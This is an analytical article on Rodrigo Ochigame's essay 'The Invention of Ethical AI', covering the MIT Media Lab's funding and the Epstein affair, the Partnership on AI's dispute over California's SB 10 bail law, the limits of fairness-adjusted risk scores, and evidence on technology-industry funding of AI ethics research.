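# Rodrigo Ochigame's "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'" and the critique of industry capture

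## Ochigame's account of the MIT Media Lab and the argument of the essay

*The Invention of “Ethical AI”* is an essay by Rodrigo Ochigame, published in The Intercept, an American online news outlet, on 20 December 2019. Ochigame argued that large technology companies had funded and steered much of the academic study of AI ethics to head off laws that would restrict their products. The essay belongs to a wider critique of industry capture, in which companies shape the research field or public body that ought to study or restrain them. Ochigame wrote partly as a witness, having worked for 14 months in a research group on AI ethics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and quoted from the group's internal emails and meetings.

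Ochigame is a historian and anthropologist of computing and an assistant professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands. They hold a bachelor's degree with highest honours from the University of California, Berkeley, according to the university's staff page in Leiden, *Rodrigo Ochigame*. They earned a doctorate at MIT with *Remodeling Rationality* (2021), a dissertation on unorthodox models of logic and computation, and were still a doctoral student when the essay appeared. They disclosed in the essay that they had volunteered for Critical Resistance, a group that campaigns to abolish prisons.

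### The Media Lab, its director and the fund

The group belonged to the MIT Media Lab, which the entrepreneur Joichi Ito directed from 2011. Ito (2026) later described raising money as a core part of the job. According to Ochigame, Ito had no formal training in AI ethics, yet President Barack Obama called him an expert on the subject in 2016, and from 2017 Ito had a large sum to spend on it.

That sum was the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which the Media Lab ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Johnson (2017), in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*, listed the donors. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta each gave $1 million.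 So about three quarters of the money came from two technology fortunes, and none came from a technology company. Ochigame writes, somewhat loosely, that the Knight Foundation "largely" supported the fund, though its share was under a fifth, and adds in the same sentence that most of the money came from Hoffman and Omidyar. They also note that Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and that Omidyar funds The Intercept.

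The first round of grants totaled $7.6 million. The Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center kept $5.9 million for work on media quality, criminal justice and self-driving cars, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. Ochigame adds that the fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI, and that the fund helped set up what became the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing (now FAccT), which Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored.

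Ito resigned over his ties to Jeffrey Epstein, which were unrelated to the events above. In *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, Ito admitted taking money for the Lab and for his own investment funds from Epstein, a financier who had just died in jail while facing sex trafficking charges. The apology appeared on 15 August 2019, as the student newspaper The Tech reported in *MIT received thousands in donations from Epstein Interests* (2019), and Ochigame stopped working for the group that same day. Ochigame objected that Ito had kept quiet about Epstein's earlier guilty plea, which the apology does not mention. Another researcher, Matias (2019), explained in *Leaving the MIT Media Lab* that work on protecting women from online abuse could not continue with integrity in a place with such ties. The New Yorker published further allegations on 6 September, and Ito resigned the next day, as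 MIT's president, Reif, announced in *Letter regarding action on the Media Lab*.

MIT then hired a law firm to trace the money. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) lists ten gifts from Epstein between 2002 and 2017, totaling $850,000. Nine of them, worth $750,000, came after his 2008 conviction, and $525,000 of that went to the Media Lab. Epstein also put $1.25 million into Ito's private ventures. When an assistant raised the conviction in June 2013, Ito replied, "I know his history and am treading carefully."

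The lawyers' findings, which came out three weeks after the essay, complicate Ochigame's claim that Ito took numerous steps to hide Epstein's name from official records. One MIT vice president did recall Ito suggesting ways to disguise the source of the money. But three vice presidents made anonymity a condition of accepting the gifts, and one of them ordered staff to mark the records accordingly. Ito has since stressed their approval and said that the investigation confirmed he broke no law or policy. Braceras and colleagues say this outright only about the officials who approved the gifts. MIT's governing committee wrote of Ito's "central role" in bringing Epstein to the university.

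The Epstein affair probably matters little to the argument against "ethical AI," which has to rest on other evidence. By the lawyers' accounting, $300,000 of the Lab's Epstein money supported the research fellow Joscha Bach and $125,000 supported Professor Neri Oxman. The remaining $100,000 arrived in 2013 for Ito to spend at will, nearly four years before the ethics fund existed. The scandal explains why Ochigame went public when they did, since they credit the example of Signe Swenson, a whistleblower in the affair.

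### From scandal to fairness tools

Ochigame starts from a puzzle. AI researchers had shown little interest in ethics for decades, and then within two or three years everyone was talking about it. Their explanation begins with the companies' troubles in 2018, when a run of disclosures led thousands of technology workers to protest against their employers' contracts, and grassroots campaigns called for legal limits, such as a ban on facial recognition by police. The companies meanwhile put out principles, tools and grants. Set side by side, the items in the essay look like this:

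| Company | Controversy | Ethics initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | March 2018: data on more than 50 million users in the hands of a political marketing firm | May 2018: "Fairness Flow", a tool to search for bias; January 2019: $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich |
| Google | March 2018: Pentagon contract for computer vision in combat zones | June 2018: "responsible practices" for AI; April 2019: end of its AI ethics council after protests over one member |
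| Amazon | May 2018: sale of facial recognition to police | March 2019: joint sponsorship, with the US National Science Foundation, of a $20 million programme on fairness in AI |
| Microsoft | June 2018: contract with the US immigration enforcement agency | January 2018: "ethical principles", with fairness first |
| IBM | September 2018: secret work on facial recognition with New York police | September 2018: "AI Fairness 360", a tool to check data and models for bias |

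Some of the ethics initiatives came before the scandals of 2018. Microsoft's principles came five months before its controversy, and the MIT-Harvard fund was already a year old by then. This doesn't refute Ochigame, who dates the start of the lobbying effort to 2016, but it means the scandals can explain only why the effort grew, not what started it.

A company persuades few people by calling its own product fair, and Ochigame notes that these corporate initiatives frequently cited academic research that Ito had supported, at least in part, through the fund. Research on algorithmic fairness, which defines fairness as a mathematical property of an algorithm or its outputs, suited them best. Suppose a facial recognition system misidentifies Black women more often than white men. If the unequal error rate is the whole problem, engineers can fix it and the police can keep the system. Someone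 who objects to the surveillance itself gains nothing from the fix, and may be worse off, since the system now works on everybody. Ochigame calls this legitimation, meaning that the research makes a practice look acceptable by correcting a technical flaw while nobody questions the purpose.

### Voluntary principles, mild rules and bans

To say what the companies wanted, Ochigame sorts the possible legal treatment of a technology into three kinds:

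1. no legal regulation, so that ethical principles and responsible practices stay voluntary;
2. moderate regulation, which encourages or requires technical adjustments that do not conflict much with profits;
3. restrictive regulation, which curbs or bans the use of the technology.

They argue that the industry tends to support voluntary principles and moderate regulation and to oppose restrictive regulation, and that talk of "ethical AI" makes this position respectable. They add that some big firms may prefer mild rules to none. A large firm can more easily pay for a specialised compliance team than a small competitor can. A company's call for regulation is therefore not evidence against Ochigame's thesis without considering which kind of regulation it calls for.

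Ochigame uses facial recognition as an example. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans. Over the same months, Microsoft supported a bill in its home state of Washington that would have required companies to get consumers' consent before identifying them and to open their software to outside tests for accuracy and bias, as Biometric Update reported in *Facial biometrics specifically addressed in proposed Washington State data protection bill*. The bill passed the state Senate by 46 votes to 1 and then stalled, the outlet reported in *Proposed Washington State facial recognition and data privacy law stalls in House*. A competing bill would have imposed a moratorium.

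In 2020, after the essay was published, Washington passed a law on facial recognition, SB 6280, again with Microsoft's support and again with a duty to allow independent testing. Biometric Update noted in *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* that the bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was a Microsoft employee. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, predicted that the law would speed up market forces against bias. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington had wanted the moratorium and opposed the law on grounds very close to Ochigame's. It argued that such rules threaten to legitimise the spread of face surveillance, and that the communities affected should first decide whether anyone may use it at all. It also pointed out that agencies had to write "accountability reports" but nobody had to approve them.

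So the scheme predicted Microsoft's position well, but it is less useful for judging how much a moderate law can do. Ochigame defines moderate regulation by its effect on company profits, which leaves out its effect on the companies' customers. A law that barely reduces a vendor's profits may still restrict the vendor's customers. SB 6280 requires a warrant or court order for ongoing surveillance and for real-time identification, and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed it, for reasons that Biometric Update describes as essentially the opposite of the ACLU's.

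### Who paid, and who was in charge

Algorithmic fairness research predates the scandals. In 2012, computer scientists at Microsoft published the paper that arguably founded the field, with Cynthia Dwork as lead author. The paper's central idea is that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. Dwork became a professor at Harvard in 2016 and kept a position at Microsoft. Ochigame took her course in 2017 and interviewed her. By Ochigame's account, Dwork said that discriminatory advertising had long troubled her, and that managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because the firm was building a new system for online advertising and it would be profitable to offer a service "free of regulatory problems".

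Ochigame is the only source for this single interview, and Microsoft declined to comment. If his account is accurate, it shows a commercial motive in the field's origins, though this may be a slightly different motive from the one the essay is about.

 A firm that wants its advertising system to stay within existing discrimination law is not yet trying to prevent new law.

Ochigame then lists the institutes that took up the subject after MIT and Harvard. A Microsoft researcher directed the Data & Society Research Institute, which began with a Microsoft grant. Another Microsoft researcher co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded. A former Google vice president co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, a Microsoft veteran headed Berkeley's Division of Data Sciences, and a member of Amazon's board headed MIT's new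 college of computing. Ito was in frequent contact with the leaders of all these institutes. The list shows that the companies had the opportunity to influence this research. Showing that they did would require comparing what the institutes published with what they would have published with other funding, which Ochigame does not do.

### The Pentagon's principles

The last supporting episode is the Defense Innovation Board's recommendation of ethical principles for the US Defense Department's use of AI. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) dates the recommendation to 31 October 2019, while Ochigame gives 1 November. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired this advisory board, and executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook sat on it. According to Ochigame, MIT gave input on the principles, and Ito told Ochigame that he had informally advised Schmidt on which academic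 ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should fund.

The board asked that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It chose "equitable" over "fair" because of a Pentagon mantra that "fights should not be fair", and it held that some systems would be "permissibly and justifiably biased". Ochigame quotes both phrases to show how far the language of ethics can stretch. The quotations are accurate, but the second is incomplete. In the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, this bias should help to target enemy combatants and also "minimize any pernicious impact on civilians". The essay omits the part about civilians.

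Other passages support Ochigame's case better than the ones they chose. The notes to the same document cite IBM's bias tool and fairness research from Google and Microsoft, an example of the exchange between companies, academics and the military that the essay describes. In its shorter *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board states that it did not design the principles to restrict the Department's capabilities. Ochigame objects that a discussion on these terms leaves no room for proposals such as a ban on drones for targeted killing.

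The Department adopted nearly identical principles in 2020, as GovCIO Media reported in *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. But Defense One (2026) describes "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as among the "blockers" that the Department's AI strategy of January 2026 sets out to remove, and reports that contracts for AI services must now allow "any lawful use". The ease with which new leadership could turn against the old vocabulary fits Ochigame's insistence that only enforceable law is enough. The change fits less well with the idea that the vocabulary was merely convenient, since officials would have little reason to attack it if it had never hindered anyone.

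### What Ochigame concedes

Ochigame considers some of the field's research useful and nuanced, especially in the humanities and social sciences. But they argue that most of the well-funded work fits the companies' agenda of adjusting controversial technologies and avoiding legal restrictions on them. They give no count to support that "most". Other scholars have disputed the essay's boldest claim, that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field.

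Ochigame believes that Dwork's intentions were honest, and says that the lobby succeeded regardless of what the people involved intended. Their account of Ito shows how this could happen. David Siegel, the co-chair of a hedge fund and a member of MIT's governing corporation, once proposed that search and social media firms regulate themselves through a private body, as securities firms on Wall Street do. Ito replied with misgivings about self-regulation and mentioned Facebook's part in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Siegel agreed with the concerns and offered to talk further. Meanwhile, Ito was describing Siegel as a "potential funder". Ochigame saw many such exchanges, and came to think that friendly criticism helped ethicists form business relationships with the people they criticised.

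This evidence also fits a milder reading, in which companies paid for research they happened to like and nobody's conclusions changed. To rule that out, Ochigame relies on an episode they saw firsthand, when their group's research on bail algorithms brought it into conflict with the Partnership on AI, which five technology companies had founded, over California bill SB 10.

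## Why Ochigame rejects fairer risk scores as a remedy

In 2018 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which would have ended cash bail. Under cash bail, people who have been arrested stay in jail until trial unless they put up a sum of money. SB 10 would have replaced the money with pretrial risk assessment, which uses records of past cases to score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone free automatically, according to the public broadcaster KQED. People accused of violent crimes would have stayed in jail, and those arrested for less serious felonies could have argued their case before a judge, who would have received the score as advice.

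The law also required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to "address the identification and mitigation of any implicit bias in assessment instruments". This is moderate regulation in Ochigame's sense, because it calls for a technical adjustment and keeps the technology in use.

### The quarrel over the Partnership's statement

In November 2018 the staff of the Partnership on AI asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council. Ochigame reports in The Intercept that the staff believed there was "room to impact this legislation". The Partnership describes itself as "not a lobbying organization", and in April its executive director had told a committee of Congress that it was merely a resource for policymakers. Ochigame concedes that it may not have met the legal definition of lobbying. SB 10 was already law by November, so the statement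 could mostly influence how the courts would carry it out.

In December Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment outright, even with adjustments that would supposedly make it fair. One colleague wrote to Ito and others that the draft would "validate" the tools by presenting the problem as a technical one that better data sets could solve. Another pointed out that neither MIT nor the ACLU had any power in the Partnership, so their membership mainly made it look legitimate. Ochigame also contrasted the draft with the position of a coalition that included Black Lives Matter and Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group where Ochigame had volunteered. The coalition held that a person's freedom "should not be reduced to an algorithm".

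The Partnership's staff revised the final version to note that many experts believe nobody can justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession" that required little of the Partnership's major firms, because none of them sold pretrial tools.

That last point complicates the charge of industry capture, since a firm with no product in a market has little there to protect. Ochigame's answer, only hinted at in a parenthesis, is that all five founding companies operated in the much larger market for facial recognition. The companies would gain if lawmakers got used to answering objections to a technology with tests and adjustments. This is a reasonable guess about motive, but none of the emails Ochigame quotes shows anyone at the companies thinking this way.

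The four researchers then urged Ito to take the Media Lab out of the Partnership. Ochigame wanted a public statement and a "counter alliance" of academic and nonprofit groups, and a colleague suggested giving the money that supported the Partnership to organisations doing more substantial work on criminal justice. Ito partly agreed. He wrote to David Siegel, the hedge fund chairman, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say." But in that message he objected to algorithms "that don't seem to work well", which is a narrower complaint than Ochigame's because it does not rule out algorithms that work better.

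The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. In January 2019 the group met Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. According to Ochigame, Suleyman and Ito openly discussed how AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though both said they had begun with nobler intentions. The written evidence for this is a message in which Ito recalled that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive". Ochigame is the only source for what Suleyman said at the meeting, and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment.

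### What the Partnership published

On 26 April 2019 the Partnership on AI released a long study of the tools, along with a press release titled *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019). The press release contains both passages that Ochigame quotes from the final statement: a list of topics under the heading of minimum requirements for responsible deployment, and the sentence about individual hearings, with two words swapped. So Ochigame was probably describing this study or a closely related document.

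The essay leaves out a recommendation that appears between those two passages. The Partnership advised policymakers either to avoid using risk assessments altogether in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways of meeting ten requirements first. It added that an overwhelming majority of the experts it had consulted thought the current tools were not ready for such decisions.

In its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, the Partnership on AI wrote that it did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards for all ten of the report's requirements. It suggested halting the tools' use in detention decisions as one option, and warned that a tool should have to outperform other possible reforms, not just cash bail. As an example, it cited a Human Rights Watch proposal that police issue citations for minor offences instead of making arrests,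 and that courts hold full adversarial hearings for serious ones.

The Partnership was more critical in print than Ochigame's essay suggests. Its footnotes even cite comments on California's draft court rules from civil rights groups and the AI Now Institute, which argued that a score can only show that a defendant resembles a riskier group, not whether that particular person has to be in jail. AI Now, one of the institutes whose technology industry funding Ochigame lists, was taking a position close to Ochigame's.

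Ochigame's objection still holds in part. The Partnership's advice offered two alternatives, and the second invites developers to improve their products. On *Peter Eckersley's homepage*, Eckersley recalls that the group he helped convene for the study agreed only on the requirements, not on whether such systems could ever be appropriate. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, calls itself a leader in studying and implementing pretrial risk assessments. Four days after the study was published, it welcomed the Partnership's work and agreed with its list of principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). The worry about legitimation was therefore plausible, since a promoter of the tools could endorse even a study this harsh. The Partnership reported that many of its own members shared this worry, fearing that governments would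 set standards that were easy to meet.

### The end of SB 10

The bail industry had gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which put SB 10 on hold. Californians voted on the law as Proposition 25 on 3 November 2020 and rejected it by 9,358,226 votes to 7,232,380, or 56.4 to 43.6 percent (GameTimePA, *2020 California Proposition 25*, 2020), so it never took effect.

The vote doesn't clearly show what voters thought of algorithms. The bail industry opposed the measure to protect its business, while Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California, as HuffPost reported, opposed it because the tools rely on racially skewed data. Other reformers supported it, including the Advancement Project, which argued that it would free people jailed only because they could not afford bail, according to JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020).

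The result kept cash bail. It also left in place the risk assessment tools that parts of the state already used, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Opponents of both systems, including the coalition, therefore won only the defeat of a statewide mandate.

### Why arrest records resist correction

Ochigame's main technical reason for rejecting the tools is that their makers train them on arrests, convictions or incarcerations, which are poor stand-ins for what people did. An invented example shows why this is hard to fix. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group reoffend. Police patrol the first group's streets more heavily and arrest 60 of its 100 reoffenders but only 30 of the second group's. A model that accurately predicts arrests will rate the first group twice as risky, at 6 percent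 against 3 percent. Anyone who checks the model against new records from the same police will find that it predicts well, even though the true rate of reoffending is 10 percent in both groups.

One might hope that a good statistician could find the distortion and take it out. But suppose that only 50 people in the second group had reoffended, and that police had caught the same share of offenders in both groups:

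| Invented case | Group | People who reoffend | Share the police catch | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal policing | First | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Unequal policing | Second | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Unequal offending | First | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Unequal offending | Second | 50 | 60% | 30 |

The arrest records are identical in the two cases, so nobody can calculate from them which case is real. A correction that is right for the first case will be wrong for the second.

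Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the police. The Partnership on AI made the same point in its first requirement and knew of no tool built with such a correction. It suggested surveys of crime victims as a second source. These could help with robbery or assault, where the victim often sees the offender, but not with drug possession, which has no such witness. The gap between arrests and offending is most notorious for drug possession. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups use it at similar rates. The Partnership also cites survey evidence that, for some other crimes in some places, arrests track offending fairly well across groups. So the argument is decisive against any fix that uses arrest data alone, but it has less force where good outside data exist.

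The distortion can also grow over time. In *Supposedly ‘fair’ algorithms can perpetuate discrimination*, Ito explains that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be rearrested, which raises the recorded rate of reoffending and leads predictive systems to send more police to the same neighbourhoods. He credits Ochigame for pointing him to some of the history in the article.

These tools also predict missed court dates, which depend less than arrests on where police patrol. But the records usually don't distinguish a defendant who fled from one who had no transport or childcare. A reminder may be enough for the second defendant, and jailing them for a risk of "flight" makes little sense. Many tools nonetheless merge missed court dates and new arrests into a single score, a practice the Partnership also rejected.

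### Fairness as a property of decisions

Better data would not have satisfied Ochigame. In 2018 they published "Beyond Legitimation" with Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar, Madars Virza and Ito, for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Weinberg's *Rethinking Fairness* (2022), a survey of critiques of the field, summarises the paper's argument, which challenges three of the qualities that researchers usually want in a risk score.

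Researchers often describe a model as predicting crime when it predicts recorded arrests, convictions or incarcerations, so a high accuracy figure doesn't show that the model predicts crime well.

Researchers also tend to call a model interpretable if they can list the steps by which it reaches a score. Ochigame and their co-authors wanted them to document the assumptions behind the steps as well. A checklist might add two points for being under 23 and one for each past arrest. A judge could follow every step without knowing why youth should count as danger, or which theory of crime led someone to choose these factors over others. Ochigame and their co-authors thought that some of those theories were biased towards mass incarceration.

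They objected to fairness research because once a tool has passed a mathematical test, its supporters can present it as the fair solution, and reforms that would put fewer people in prison drop out of the discussion. The reforms they had in mind were shorter sentences, the abolition of mandatory minimum sentences and the end of cash bail. SB 10 would have ended cash bail, but by tying that reform to a technology they opposed. They proposed treating fairness as a property of decisions, which particular people have to justify in a particular setting and from stated political commitments. They warned against "the false and dangerous claim that fairness is a technical and apolitical matter".

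If this argument is right, no vendor can sell a tool certified as fair, because one court might use a score to release people while another uses it to detain them. But the proposal gives a legislature less help in choosing between imperfect systems. Someone still has to compare how many people each system jails, and whom, and that comparison needs much the same kind of statistics.

It is also a little odd that Ito co-wrote the paper's warning about legitimation, because his colleagues asked him to act on such a warning that same year and he did not.

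### What insurers meant by fairness

A month after the essay, Ochigame argued in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that people have tried for centuries to settle political conflicts by calculation, and that others have repeatedly organised against the resulting definitions of fairness. The article draws mostly on other historians' work.

One early case is the 1654 letters between the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, which are often credited with starting the mathematics of probability. They asked how two gamblers should divide the stakes if their game is interrupted. Suppose each has put in 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes everything, and they have to stop when one leads two rounds to one. If they played another round, the leader would either win all 64 coins or be level, with a fair claim to 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32 and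 has an even chance of the other 32, so a fair share is 48. Both players can accept this answer because the calculation favours neither of them. Ochigame cites the historian Alain Desrosières's view that Pascal had found a new way to keep an arbiter above private interests, a role that theologians had filled before.

The gamblers, however, had agreed to the rules of their game. In 1881, life insurance companies in the United States began charging different rates by race. Cooperative insurers had charged all their policyholders the same, but Prudential and Metropolitan penalised African Americans and pointed to differences in average mortality. In 1884 Julius C. Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts born in South Carolina before the Civil War, proposed a bill to forbid the practice. His opponents cited death statistics. Chappelle and his allies talked instead about what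 African Americans could achieve in the future and their potential for equality. The bill passed, and five other states passed similar ones.

Activists had less success in the 1970s, when civil rights and feminist groups attacked insurers for pricing by risk group. The industry answered with a campaign for "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. It presented the matter as too technical for activists to judge, and by the early 1980s it had defeated their push for a federal law against pricing by sex. Ito, drawing on the historian Caley Horan, blamed the defeat partly on the activists' tactics. They had disputed particular statistics and categories but had not asked whether individual risk was the right basis for insurance.

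The parallel with SB 10 explains why Ochigame was unwilling to help improve a statement about bias. Chappelle won without showing that the death statistics were wrong, whereas the later activists argued on the industry's terms and lost. Two episodes can't establish a rule, though. A state law in the 1880s and a federal one a century later faced different opponents, and the insurers might have won in the 1970s whatever the activists had argued.

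Ochigame also acknowledges an important difference between the insurers, who equated fairness with accurate prediction, and today's researchers, who usually treat fairness as a separate requirement that may conflict with accuracy or profit. The researchers do so because they recognise that an accurate system can still discriminate.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that its scores were equally accurate for both races. As Weinberg recounts, both sides had a point. The invented groups above show how this can happen. Suppose a tool labels 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second as high risk, and police later arrest half of those labelled in each group. The label then corresponds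 to the same chance of arrest in both groups. But among the people police never arrested, the tool labelled 40 out of 940 in the first group as high risk and 20 out of 970 in the second, so the error rate is about twice as high in the first group. As long as arrest rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no tool can equalise every measure of fairness at once.

This is an advance on the 1970s, when insurers would have considered only the label's accuracy. But both measures use arrests as the ground truth, so neither would reveal unequal policing. They also don't settle whether a court should jail anyone for a predicted offence. Ochigame objects that researchers present the trade-off between fairness and utility as though it were the whole problem, and omit the political struggle over whether to restrict such systems by law.

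### Green's case for reforming the field

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, accepts most of this diagnosis and wants to reform fairness research around it. Weinberg cites an earlier paper in which Green and Lily Hu argued that using predictions of reoffending, even accurate ones, punishes Black people for having lived in conditions that lead to crime. Green has since developed this argument into a distinction between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. Substantive equality also considers the social hierarchy that produced the differences between people, and how the decision will affect those it goes against.

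Green's argument differs from the one about arrest data because he holds that the racial gap in reoffending is partly real, a result of past and present discrimination, and not just an error of measurement. Even with a perfect risk score, a larger share of Black defendants would therefore go to jail. His case is harder to answer than Ochigame's because better records would not remove the disparity.

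Green looks for remedies outside the score. Governments can reduce the differences that feed into it through housing, welfare and education, which lower crime. They can also reduce the harm a high score does to a person, by detaining fewer people before trial or by offering support to those rated high risk. "Interventions over Predictions", a 2018 paper by Barabas, Dinakar, Virza, Ito and Jonathan Zittrain, had already taken a similar approach. Green would choose a reform first and only then ask whether an algorithm would help. Sometimes it would, as when states use software to clear old criminal records, but often it will be better to build nothing. Green would keep the existing mathematical tests where neither hierarchy nor serious harm is at stake.

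Ochigame could accept nearly all of these reforms, but disagrees with Green about whether the research field can be trusted to pursue them. Green's method begins by asking whether a disparity reflects social hierarchy. He admits that researchers in the formal tradition tend to answer no, even about pretrial detention, and that technology companies benefit when they do. He proposes giving disadvantaged communities a significant voice in the answer. Ochigame had watched the Partnership consult its academic and nonprofit members and concluded that they had no power there.

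## Replies to the essay and the evidence on industry influence

None of the people or organisations that Ochigame criticised appears to have published a direct reply to the essay. Ito did not answer The Intercept's requests for comment. Most published responses come from academics who also criticise the industry.

In *Economies of Virtue* (2022), Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted the essay and praised Ochigame for saying openly what most people hear only in whispers. By an "economy of virtue" they mean a network in which companies, universities and campaign groups trade ethics research for money and reputation. The company looks responsible, and the researcher gets a grant or a job. They argue that the trade lasts only while the research doesn't interfere with the company's business. Their example is Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper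 on the problems of large language models. They also disclose that their book began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from a learned academy, and that they knew when they applied that AI ethics was an easy subject to fund. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, uses the same idea, with companies as the "buyer" and university ethics labs as the "suppliers".

Other critics use the essay as evidence. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, quote the emails of Ochigame's colleagues to show that the nonprofit members of the Partnership on AI had no power in it. This adds no new witness, since the emails come from the same few people in the same lab. Better support came in October 2020, when the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership. Access Now wrote in an open letter that it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies'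 attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) quote the letter in their evaluation of the MIT-Harvard fund. Ochigame had wanted the Media Lab to leave publicly in the same way almost two years earlier.

### How old the field is

Ochigame writes that AI ethics "barely existed before 2017" and calls it a field "conjured by a corporate lobby", but concedes that "a handful of papers" had appeared earlier under other descriptions. The history in Phan and colleagues shows that there was more than a handful. Dwork's paper on fairness was in circulation by 2011. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, who ran a data privacy lab at Harvard, published a study of racial discrimination in online advertising, and New York University held a conference on governing algorithms. In February 2014 a coalition of American civil rights groups issued principles for the use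 of big data. That August the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst set out how data-driven decisions could break discrimination law. The same year computer scientists held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FATML), which grew into the FAccT conference.

Companies were involved from the start. Dwork worked at Microsoft, and so did Kate Crawford, who wrote an early article on hidden biases in big data. But Ochigame dates the lobbying effort to 2016, so that effort can't explain work from 2011 to 2014. The civil rights groups also had their own reasons to care about discrimination.

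Donors to the MIT-Harvard fund remember things more as Ochigame does. One told Etulain and colleagues that in 2016 the field "hadn't taken shape at all". This is useful testimony from the other side, although funders have some reason to remember the field as undeveloped before they arrived.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and later left the field disillusioned, gives a different account. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) credits the movement to a coalition of civil rights groups, academics and journalists, united by the belief that technology should serve justice as well as profit. In his account, they settled on fairness without any company telling them to. It gave computer scientists a clean mathematical problem and legal scholars a new use for existing discrimination law, and journalists could make readers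 angry about unequal error rates much more easily than about missing rights of appeal. Companies found the focus on fairness less threatening than demands for systemic reform, so they co-opted the movement and renamed it "AI ethics" or "responsible AI".

Narayanan's theory of coalitions assumes that shared beliefs hold such groups together more than money does, so it does not test how much the money mattered. But his order of events fits the dates better than Ochigame's. It also removes most of the tension between the essay and Ochigame's own *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, which traces attempts to calculate fairness back to the seventeenth century. Companies could have invented "ethical AI" as a label and a set of well-funded institutions, even though the subject was old. The word "conjured" is harder to defend than the charge that companies renamed and enlarged a field that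 others had started. Nobody knows how far that field would have grown without them.

### What funding does to research

The best-known figure on industry money in AI ethics is 58%, the share of AI ethics professors with available funding information who had received grants or awards from large technology companies at some point in their careers. Abdalla and Abdalla calculated it by searching public information on 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from any of 14 such companies. They found 49 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020. Funding information was available for 33 of them, and 19 of those 33 had taken money from at least one of the companies.

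| Professors with known funding or work history | Grants or awards from the companies | Any financial tie, including student funding and past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have grants than those who worked on AI in general, so the 58% figure is not evidence that companies singled out ethicists. The grants also may not have paid for ethics research, since a professor with one paper on fairness and a grant for work on databases would count. The 97% figure is broader still, because a single student internship is enough to count. The sample is also so small that, depending on the 16 professors whose funding is unknown, the true share with grants could be anywhere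 from 39% to 71%.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. They compare these companies with the tobacco industry, whose intentions became known only when lawsuits forced it to release internal documents. They argue that funding can influence academics even without such an intention, because people who depend on grants will propose work that funders like. This is plausible, but they did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

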